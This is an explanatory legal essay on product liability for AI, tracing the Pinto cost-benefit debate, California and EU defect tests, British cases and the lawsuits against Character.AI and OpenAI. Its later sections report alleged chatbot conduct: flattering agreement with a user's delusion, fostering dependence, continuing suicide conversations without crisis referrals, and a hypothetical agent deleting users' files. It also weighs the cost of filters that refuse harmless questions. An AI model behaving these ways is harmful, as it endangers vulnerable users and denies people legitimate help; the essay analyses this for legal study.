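The axle, bumper, reinforcement and crush space would have cost $15.30 in total, less than 1% of the car's target price. They would have kept the tank safe when a car of that size hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Adding a bladder or a shield would have raised that range to 40 to 45 miles per hour. The appeal judges had to read disputed evidence in favor of the side that won at trial, so Ford might not have agreed with every figure.

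Many people know the case for Ford's cost-benefit analysis. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because this internal analysis showed that acting sooner was unprofitable. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed the calculation. Ford estimated that changes costing $11 per vehicle would cost $137 million across 12.5 million vehicles and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which it valued at $49.5 million in total.

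But that memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not the Pinto's tank, and covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. Ford wrote it in 1973 in response to a proposed federal rule, after the Pinto was already on sale, so it cannot explain why Ford put the tank where it did. The value of $200,000 for a death came from the government's highway safety agency.

The jury in *Grimshaw* never saw the memo, because the judge excluded it. It did see a 1971 report in which Ford engineers recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective covers or bladders to the fuel tanks of several models. A former Ford executive, Harley Copp, also testified that senior managers knew about the crash tests and went ahead to save money. *Mother Jones* had misread the memo, but there was other evidence that Ford had put off safety improvements because of their cost.

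### Was the Pinto's fix worth its price?

With hindsight, we can make a rough Hand formula calculation for the Pinto. Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at over two million, so the $15.30 package would have cost about $31 million in total. The federal highway safety agency later counted 27 deaths and 24 burn injuries in rear-end Pinto fires up to mid-1977, which come to about $7 million at the memo's prices of $200,000 per death and $67,000 per injury. Even if the package had prevented all of them, it would have cost more than the harm it avoided, so the Hand formula would not have required it.

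The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. American regulators now use about $10 million, or roughly $1.3 million in early-1970s dollars. At that value, the 27 deaths alone come to $35 million, so the package was worth fitting. HSE's disproportion factor of 10 would also reverse the result, even at the memo's prices.

The result also depends on which alternative design the claimant proposes. The shield alone would have cost about $4.7 million for two million cars. At the memo's prices, it was worth fitting if it prevented at least about two-thirds of the harm. A claimant therefore has a stronger case when they propose the cheapest change that would have worked, rather than the safest possible car.

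The judge in *Grimshaw* gave the jurors only the consumer-expectation test, because the California Supreme Court had decided *Barker* just two weeks before they began to deliberate. Ford argued on appeal that the jurors should also have been told to weigh the design's risks and benefits. The Court of Appeals of California replied that this would have hurt Ford, which would have had to prove that the benefits of the Pinto's design outweighed its dangers.

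The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after a deduction for settlements with other companies, and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, mainly because it was 44 times the compensation before that deduction. The appeal court upheld the smaller amount in 1981. It said that without punitive damages a manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay injured people than to fix a defect. The federal fine for a series of related violations was at most $800,000.

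The appeal court also condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", yet a risk-utility test requires someone to compare lives with money. A company that counts the harm to other people at a fair value is different from one that counts only its own savings, but a jury looking at a burned child may not care about the difference. Companies therefore have a reason to keep no records, as they do in negligence. But without a calculation, an AI developer has little to show that its design was reasonable.

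### The case for and against each test

GM told the court in *Soule* that the consumer-expectation test was an "unworkable, amorphic, fleeting standard". It argued that consumers know little about how safe a complex product could be, and that their opinions can be unstable or unreasonable. It also argued that a jury may focus on the one accident before it and forget everyone else who uses the product. Moving a car's fuel tank, for example, might prevent one kind of fire but increase the risk of injury in more common types of crash.

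The Supreme Court of California answered that people have some legitimate expectations about product safety, and that the consumer expectations test causes little trouble if judges apply it only to those. This answer is good for cars, which people have used for more than a century, but weaker for a product whose users are still finding out what it does.

Expectations can also be too low. If everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, an invented fact may not violate anyone's expectations. Where courts use only the expectation test, a developer could weaken its legal duty by telling users often enough that its product is unreliable. California avoids this by letting the injured person rely instead on a comparison of the design's risks and benefits. The Supreme Court of California also recognized that consumers may expect too little because they do not know how safe a product could be.

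The main complaint about the risk-utility test is that it favors the side with the engineering data. The trial in Soule involved experts in metallurgy, orthopedics, biomechanics, design and crash simulation. Few injured people can pay for such experts without a lawyer who expects a large award, so small injuries may never reach court. Under the Restatement (Third), the claimant must also prove that the alternative design would have worked, often against the company that ran all the tests.

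In *Soule*, the court kept the burden of proof on the maker, although an industry group argued that claimants can obtain the company's documents before trial. The court reasoned that documents do not give an injured person the maker's technical knowledge. GM also objected that it would have to prove that no safer design existed. The court answered that the maker only has to show that its design does more good than harm, and that the design need not be the safest possible.

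*Barker*'s allocation of the burden of proof seems right for AI too, for the same reason as under ALARP. An outsider who can only type questions into a finished chatbot would struggle to show what different training would have done.

### What expectations can settle about AI

A court could apply the consumer-expectation test to an AI model only if most users shared an expectation of how it should behave. A few such expectations probably exist already. A person who asks an AI agent to sort photographs does not expect it to delete them, and a parent does not expect a homework helper to encourage a child's suicide. Jurors could judge these failures without knowing how a neural network works, just as they could judge a car that exploded at a stoplight.

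Most failures are less clear. Users know that a chatbot sometimes gives wrong medical advice, but they have no common view on whether one dangerous answer in 10,000 is too many. They also form their expectations on one model and then use its successor, which may give better medical advice but express uncertainty less reliably. The test also offers little to people who never chose the product. A patient whose hospital loses access to its computers in an AI-assisted attack had no expectations about the model.

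A 2026 social media case in California shows how a court may react to a product without a common use. Young users sued Meta, YouTube and other companies over features they said were addictive. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta* dismissed the product liability claims before trial, partly because social media is not a tangible product. The judge also rejected both design tests because everyone uses social media differently. The negligence claims went ahead, and a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence in March 2026.

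General-purpose AI has an even wider range of uses, so the same reasoning would exclude it. SCOCAblog argues that the judge confused what users see with what the company built. A hammer is a product whether someone uses it to build a house or hang a picture, and features such as autoplay and endless scrolling work the same way for every user. A federal court handling similar cases took this approach and considered each feature separately.

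For AI, this approach would work best for parts that a developer can switch on or off, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or a filter that detects talk of suicide. It is harder to apply to the model itself, because the model has no separate part that produces bad legal advice and that a court could examine. People suing AI companies have used both design tests, usually by focusing on particular features and missing safeguards.

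### What an alternative design would be for an AI model

The risk-utility test requires a different version of the product for comparison. For an AI model, that version could have different training, a filter on its answers, or a rule that it must refuse certain requests. A court would have to know how much harm the change prevents and how much less useful it makes the model.

Suppose a chatbot's advice about medicines leads to 50 serious injuries a year (all figures here are invented). A filter would prevent 40 of them, but it would also block two million harmless questions, and ten people would be seriously injured because they didn't get advice that would have kept them safe. The filter therefore prevents 30 injuries on balance. If each injury costs $140,000 and each blocked question costs its user $1 in wasted time, the filter saves $4.2 million and costs users $2 million. The chatbot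 would therefore be defective without the filter, assuming the filter costs little to run.

If the filter blocked five million harmless questions without causing any more injuries, its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The ten people it harms are also easy to overlook, because a court sees the patient who received bad advice but rarely the one who would have been injured because a chatbot refused to answer. Moving a car's fuel tank to prevent one kind of accident raises the same problem. Developers would need to measure unnecessary refusals as carefully as dangerous answers across the model's many uses.

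These comparisons are in one respect easier for AI than for cars, because a developer can run thousands of recorded questions through a model with and without a filter, at little cost and without injuring anyone. The results would still be imperfect, because people rephrase blocked questions and attackers look for gaps. A change in training is harder to evaluate than a filter because it may require an expensive new training run and can change many behaviors at once. A model that gives safer medical answers might write worse code or refuse more legal questions.

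A comparison also requires the version of the model that caused the harm. After Soule's crash, a salvage dealer threw away the damaged floor, repaired the Camaro and sold it, leaving only the broken bracket as evidence. A developer may replace a model within months, or change its filters without telling anyone. Courts could apply the risk-utility test much better if developers had to keep old versions, with their settings and safeguards, and let independent experts test them.

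Sometimes no safer alternative design will exist. For example, nobody may know how to let defenders use a model to find software flaws without letting criminals do the same. Under the Restatement (Third), the injured person would then usually lose, as in negligence. The injured person has a better chance under *Barker*. The court expressly left open whether a very dangerous product can be defective when no safer design is feasible, and the maker still has the burden of proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. For a general-purpose model, that could again require figures for every foreseeable use.

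## The safety people are entitled to expect: the European Union's 2024 product liability directive

In California, an injured person can win by proving that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The European test is similar, but it depends on what people are *entitled* to expect, which may be more or less than they actually expect.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps this test from a 1985 directive and extends it to software. It covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, so whether an injured person has a claim may depend on when the model was released.

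Liability is strict, but the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), or damage to property and data that the owner does not use for work. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would not. Someone denied a loan because of a biased model would have to rely on other laws.

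### AI as a product

The directive lists software as a product, so European courts won't have the problem of the American judge in the social media case, who doubted that something intangible could be one. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether customers download the software or use it over the internet.

Many companies build their products on another company's model, which counts as a component. If a flaw in the model makes the product defective, the injured person can sue either company for the full amount. The model's developer has a defense if it proves that the fault lay in the product's design or in the other company's instructions. A criminal's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the maker owes, but the claimant must still show that the product was defective. The directive exempts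 free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for it.

The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, which could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours, had a painful skin reaction and sued. The Court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user could reply that the chatbot's software produces the advice rather than just carrying it as a newspaper does, so bad advice is a sign that the software works badly. That seems the better view, but the directive does not settle the question.

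### What a court considers

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including every reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as when a user loses concentration or a child behaves as children do. A maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice under the chat window that the model makes mistakes would not by itself protect a developer.

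Another factor is a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release. Most chatbots do not retrain themselves while people use them, but many remember earlier conversations and connect to new tools. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is responsible for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. This rule is demanding for general-purpose models, which are useful largely because of abilities nobody programmed individually.

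Manufacturers generally have a defense if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Union's directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, and courts take into account when that control ended. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore remains responsible for the model's safety while it is in service. If researchers publish a way around the safeguards and the developer does nothing for months, the missing fix could be the defect. Releasing a better model does not by itself make the old one defective. It is less clear whether a developer controls a model that anyone can download.

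Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Breaching some of the EU AI Act's duties may trigger this presumption. Complying with safety requirements gives a company more limited help, since it is a complete defense only if compliance itself caused the defect.

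### Proving a defect in a neural network

Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would be useful when the evidence consists of millions of lines of logs.

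If the company does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, the court presumes that the product was defective. An AI agent that deleted someone's family photographs instead of sorting them would probably count as such a malfunction, and the directive covers the loss of personal data. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

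A further presumption deals with technically complex products. The court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that the difficulty is excessive.

How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. German courts normally require proof well above "more likely than not", so the presumption lowers the standard of proof considerably there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant gains little unless the courts take "likely" to mean something less than that.

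The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the user ordered the deletion. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, which negligence law can discourage. But the duty of disclosure covers only evidence the company has. A developer that never tested its model for a danger has no test results to hand over, and the directive does not expressly presume a defect in that case.

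### Infected blood and artificial hips

British judges have discussed the meaning of "entitled to expect" at length. Britain adopted the 1985 directive through the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which requires the safety that "persons generally are entitled to expect", and kept the Act after leaving the EU. British rulings do not bind EU courts, but they show how much judges can disagree about nearly the same words.

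In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test for finding the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that the public could not be entitled to expect the impossible. Mr Justice Burton ruled against them, holding that nobody had told the public about the risk and that patients were entitled to expect clean blood. He treated the cost of precautions and whether the authorities could have avoided the infections as irrelevant.

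Burton's approach covers cases where nobody knows a worthwhile precaution, which negligence and ALARP do not. It also means that a producer can be liable for harm it could not have prevented.

Later judges were more forgiving of manufacturers. In *Wilkes v. DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a man's artificial hip broke about three years after his operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom found no defect, reasoning that safety is relative and no implant is free of risk. A court may consider whether a product's benefits justify its risks, and whether a safer design was practicable and at what cost. Compliance with regulations also counts in the manufacturer's favor but does not decide the case.

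*Gee v. DePuy* (2018) concerned artificial hips in which a metal ball moved against a metal liner. More than 300 patients said that metal debris had damaged the surrounding tissue and forced them to have another operation. Mrs Justice Andrews held that shedding debris was not in itself a defect, because all artificial hips shed some. The patients had to prove that this hip was appreciably more likely to fail within ten years than the others available when it came on the market in 2002, and they failed to do so.

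*A Practical Guide to the Consumer Protection Act* (2022), by the barristers' chambers 2TG, explains that a court judges what people were entitled to expect when the maker supplied the product, but can use anything discovered about the product since. Years of data on hip implant failures were therefore relevant in *Gee*. For an AI model, the equivalent would be incident reports and test results from after its release.

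Suppose an AI agent that organizes personal files destroys some of them once in every 10,000 jobs, and no developer knows how to do better. A judge who followed *National Blood Authority* would ignore the developer's inability to fix the problem. Under *Gee*, the result would depend on what the agent was compared with. It might be no worse than rival agents but much worse than ordinary software, which does not delete files without being told to. The court in *Gee* compared the hip with others that surgeons could have used. By that reasoning, a court should consider how the user would otherwise have organized the files, including without AI. If it considered only rival agents, a whole industry could share a low standard without any of its products being defective, a result Hand refused to accept in *The T.J. Hooper*.

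### One flaw in every copy

In 2015 the European Court of Justice decided a case about heart devices, *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik*. The manufacturer had discovered that a seal in some of its pacemakers could gradually decay, which might run the battery down early and stop the pacemaker without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing the devices. Two patients had theirs replaced, and their health insurer sued for the cost of the operations. No expert had examined the old pacemakers, so nobody could show that either had a decaying seal.

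The Court held that patients are entitled to expect a very high level of safety from a pacemaker because they depend on it to stay alive. If devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may therefore treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. The manufacturer also had to pay for the replacement operations if they were necessary to remove the danger. In a related case about a defibrillator with a faulty magnetic switch, the Court left it to the German court to decide whether turning the switch off would have been enough.

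With the pacemakers, the uncertainty was about which devices had the fault. Exact copies of an AI model all have the same flaws, as HSE said of reactor software in 1992, so the uncertainty is about which users will trigger a flaw and be harmed by it.

The ruling could still help people injured by AI. Under the new directive's recitals, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a particular version of a model fit that description better than most products do. If one claimant proved that a version had a dangerous flaw, later claimants could rely on that finding instead of investigating the model again, though they would still have to show that the flaw caused their own injuries. A developer could also object that the copies were different products because, for example, one company had added a filter and another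 had connected the model to a bank account.

A potential defect also has to mean more than some chance of failure. Otherwise every general-purpose model would be defective, since all of them will sometimes make a serious mistake. The Court was concerned with an abnormal potential for damage in a product that keeps people alive. A flaw that made a medical AI system miss heart attacks in women could meet that description, but an occasional wrong date in a history essay would not.

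The larger obstacle is that a claimant must have suffered damage that the directive covers. The pacemaker patients had undergone surgery, which is a bodily injury even when it succeeds. Someone who stops using a chatbot after reading about a flaw has suffered no such damage. Under *Boston Scientific*, a developer could therefore have to pay for removing an implant controlled by a faulty model, but probably not for replacing a faulty chatbot before anyone gets hurt.

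### Risks that no one could have discovered

Under the development-risk defense, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the defense, the European Court of Justice added that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. The Court's legal adviser had given the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European company could hardly be expected to find.

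The blood authorities tried this defense in 2001 and lost. Burton held that it covers only unknown risks, not known risks that a producer cannot detect in a particular item. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not use it for an invented fact in a particular answer, since it is well known that models invent facts. A kind of failure that no researcher had seen or predicted might qualify, depending on how broadly a court described the known risk. If a court counted the general risk that models sometimes behave in unexpected ways as a known risk, the defense would never apply to AI.

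For the defense to apply, the new directive also requires the defect to have been undiscoverable for as long as the product was within the manufacturer's control, not only when it went on sale. A developer that runs its own model would lose the defense once anyone could discover the flaw, so it has a reason to follow outside research and fix problems quickly.

Countries can drop the defense. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from about August 2026, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. The survey found that only three of the 27 member states had finished putting the directive into national law, less than four months before the December 9 deadline.

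| Progress by about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

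If a country is late in adopting the directive, injured people there generally cannot use it to sue a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but some older statutes may leave little room for this.

Claims outside the directive depend mostly on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring AI liability rules back, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

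### The Law Commission's review

CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* says that Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by the same deadline, but the rest of the UK does not have to follow it. There, the 1987 Act probably does not cover a chatbot. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarizes a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, which concluded that strict liability typically applies to AI only as part of a tangible product. Someone injured by a robot's software may therefore have a claim under the Act that they would not have if the same software had injured them through a website.

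The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) recorded concerns from lawyers, insurers, industry and consumer groups that the Act needs reform. *Product liability* summarizes the provisional proposals the commission published in October 2026. The proposals would count AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them, and would also count the design features of social media platforms. They include a rebuttable presumption of defect, a way of sharing risk where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, and compensation for lost data. The existing defenses would stay, with updates for digital products.

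These proposals would bring British law closer to the directive, but the consultation does not close until January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament late that year.

The commission also wants a clearer and more structured way to decide what counts as a defect. Almost 40 years after the Act introduced the present test, the commission reports uncertainty about what courts should consider when they apply it.

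### Does "entitled" supply a standard?

The directive sets the standard at the safety people are entitled to expect, so a developer can't lower its legal duty just by persuading the public to expect little. The directive also protects people who never used the product, since its recitals refer to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect.

Courts can also apply the test to a product with no single use. The Legal 500 guide calls the test flexible because it covers everything from toys to medical devices, and the same flexibility could extend to one model's many uses. A court case concerns an injury that happened in one particular use, such as sorting photographs or talking to a distressed teenager. The judge only has to decide what people may expect of the model in that use, not whether the whole model is safe.

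But the word does not specify how much risk is too much in that use. Burton and Andrews worked from the same statute and reached very different conclusions about what people could expect. Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, identifies a further difficulty in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). AI products behave, while traditional products have fixed conditions such as a weak seal. The law has standards of behavior for people and companies, but not for products. A judge can compare one hip's failure rate with another's, but has no obvious measure for an AI agent's decision to delete a file.

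The word "entitled" therefore leaves most of the question to the judge. That works for compensating an injured person, since judges will decide some cases using presumptions and safety rules and others using common sense. It is much less useful to a developer trying to work out before release whether a model is safe enough. Court rulings could fill in the standard for each kind of use, but only slowly. In *Gee*, the court decided in 2018 what patients had been entitled to expect of a hip implant that went on the market in 2002.

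## Product liability claims against chatbots: Garcia v. Character Technologies and the ChatGPT cases

Since October 2024, American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and killings. They claim negligence and argue that the chatbots were defective products. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's design was defective. Judges have decided only whether particular cases may continue, so most of what follows is allegation.

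### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a celebrity, a teacher or someone from a television series. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company that makes it.

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes about sex, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the chatbot, and died by suicide.

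Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and they asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a federal judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they state a plausible legal claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

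### Conway's distinction between design and ideas

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, and that product liability covers only products. Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second), which gives tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts have also generally refused to treat words, images or ideas as products. Conway cited two cases in which people blamed video games for inspiring killers, and both courts held that the ideas in a game are not a product.

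A Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft supported the other side. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who said the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea it expressed.

Conway drew the same distinction. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the chatbots' remarks about suicide. Others were about design, namely that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

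The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A missing age check is clearly design, and a particular remark about suicide is clearly content. But a chatbot's human mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm" or insisting that it is a real person, are both design and expression because they consist of words, and Conway counted them as design.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected them because users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. But she said the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and had compared the chatbots to video game characters without showing how the two were alike. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, which left the question open.

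On negligence, Conway applied a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the dangers, and they controlled the app. Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and helped build it into the app. Companies that supply models for other companies' products could face the same kind of claim.

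Conway permanently dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia. The court refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the case later settled before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeal court could review Conway's reasoning.

### How commentators read the order

Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and she postponed deciding whether its output is speech. Some commentators took the order to mean more than that, including in an article titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

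Critics think Conway's distinction hides what the case was about. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that Garcia was suing over a chatbot's words, which are speech because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, as video games do. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory. The critics have a point about the chatbot's last messages, but their argument is weaker against the missing age check, which the company could have added without changing anything its chatbots said to adults.

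### The ChatGPT cases

Character.AI is mainly for conversation with characters. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and the cases over it are a harder test for product liability law. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of these cases so that one judge could handle their common questions. OpenAI supported coordination, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

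The plaintiffs' lawyers had first asked the court to coordinate eight cases. Five were about people aged 16 to 48 who had died, and three were about adults who said they had developed delusions. All eight concerned GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. In their petition, the lawyers blamed these features for making users psychologically dependent:

- a memory that stored intimate details from earlier conversations
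- a manner that imitated human empathy
- a strong tendency to agree with users and affirm their feelings
- constant prompts to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which could take the place of human company

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows how the lawyers connect such features to an injury. Lines began using ChatGPT in August 2023 for ordinary tasks, such as writing a poem, and later asked it about meals and weightlifting. By late 2024 he had told it that he had bipolar disorder. In March 2025, during a manic episode, he wrote that he believed he was Jesus Christ but worried that this was a delusion. GPT-4o allegedly replied that doubt was "part of the journey". Lines also alleges that when he asked for help on the day he attempted suicide, the chatbot did not give him a crisis line number.

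The families rely on both of California's design tests. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, use both the consumer-expectation test and the risk-benefit test, as McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains. Using both makes tactical sense because the Shamblins would still have the risk-benefit test if a judge followed *Soule* and ruled out the consumer-expectation test.

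### The safer designs

Most of the designs the families propose are familiar software features. The Raines want a court order requiring age checks, parental controls, quarterly audits, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. The Shamblins also say ChatGPT should have referred their son to crisis help. Each change has a likely drawback, which a jury would have to weigh under the risk-benefit test.

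| Alleged defect | Safer design | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT continues conversations about suicide | End them automatically | People in distress lose someone to talk to |
| It fails to direct people to help | Refer them to a crisis line | Some referrals go to people who don't need them, such as novelists |
| It agrees with delusions | Train it to be less agreeable | It may contradict people who are right |
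| Children use it unsupervised | Check ages and add parental controls | Adults have to prove their age |

The Raines have a strong argument that their main proposal was feasible. They allege that OpenAI already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages and that nothing happened as a result. If these allegations are true, the precaution was already available to the company, much as Ford had cheap ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank.

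Even if the change is feasible, it could do more harm than good. Someone who cannot get the lyrics of a song loses very little, but a suicidal person whose conversation suddenly ends might be worse off. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If one in 1,000 of them mentioned suicide in a given week, automatically ending those conversations would cut off more than 700,000 people. A jury would need evidence about what people do after being cut off. Referring them to a crisis line while continuing the conversation might be safer.

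On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a blog post that it hoped to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less effective in long conversations. That acknowledgment helps the Raines show that the company knows of a weakness, but they still have to show that the weakness contributed to their son's death.

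### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail. The families' negligence claims could still proceed, because negligence, unlike strict liability, does not require a product, as the social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta* showed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling such a ruling "dispositive".

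AI companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. This defense looks weak for chatbots because the developer's own model generates the answers.

In its response to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

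The misuse argument is weaker, because *Barker* covers foreseeable uses and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without asking their parents.

Causation is a more serious problem for the families. Many people who die by suicide have never used a chatbot, and some of the plaintiffs were ill beforehand. A family must prove that the defect contributed substantially to the death, though not that ChatGPT was the only cause. Chat logs help because they record exactly what the user and the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what the user would have done if the conversation had ended.

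The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT already had one of the safeguards that families ask for, but also that it repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation, which is why the Raines want it to end such conversations.

### Can anyone trace an answer to a design choice?

A developer might argue that a chatbot's answers do not come from its design in the way that a collapsing wheel comes from a weak bracket. National Law Review supports this argument by quoting Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the instruction that produced the result. If nobody can link a chatbot's harmful answer to a particular instruction, it is hard to say which part of the design was defective or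 what the alternative design would have been.

One reply is that courts can examine choices they already know how to judge. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. OpenAI's staff know whether they programmed the system to end a conversation after it detected talk of suicide, even if they don't know why GPT-4o produced a particular word.

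Plaintiffs can also prove the effect of a design without explaining how the model produced any single answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts run 10,000 recorded conversations through a model, and it encourages self-harm in 300 of them without a safeguard and in 30 with it. The safeguard reduces harmful answers by 90%.

A particular family could also use these figures to try to prove causation. A safeguard that stops 90% of such answers would probably have stopped the one their relative received, but one that stops only 40% probably would not have, and the family would need other evidence. The 40% safeguard could still be well worth adopting, so a design without it could fail the risk-benefit test even though many of the people it harmed could not prove causation.

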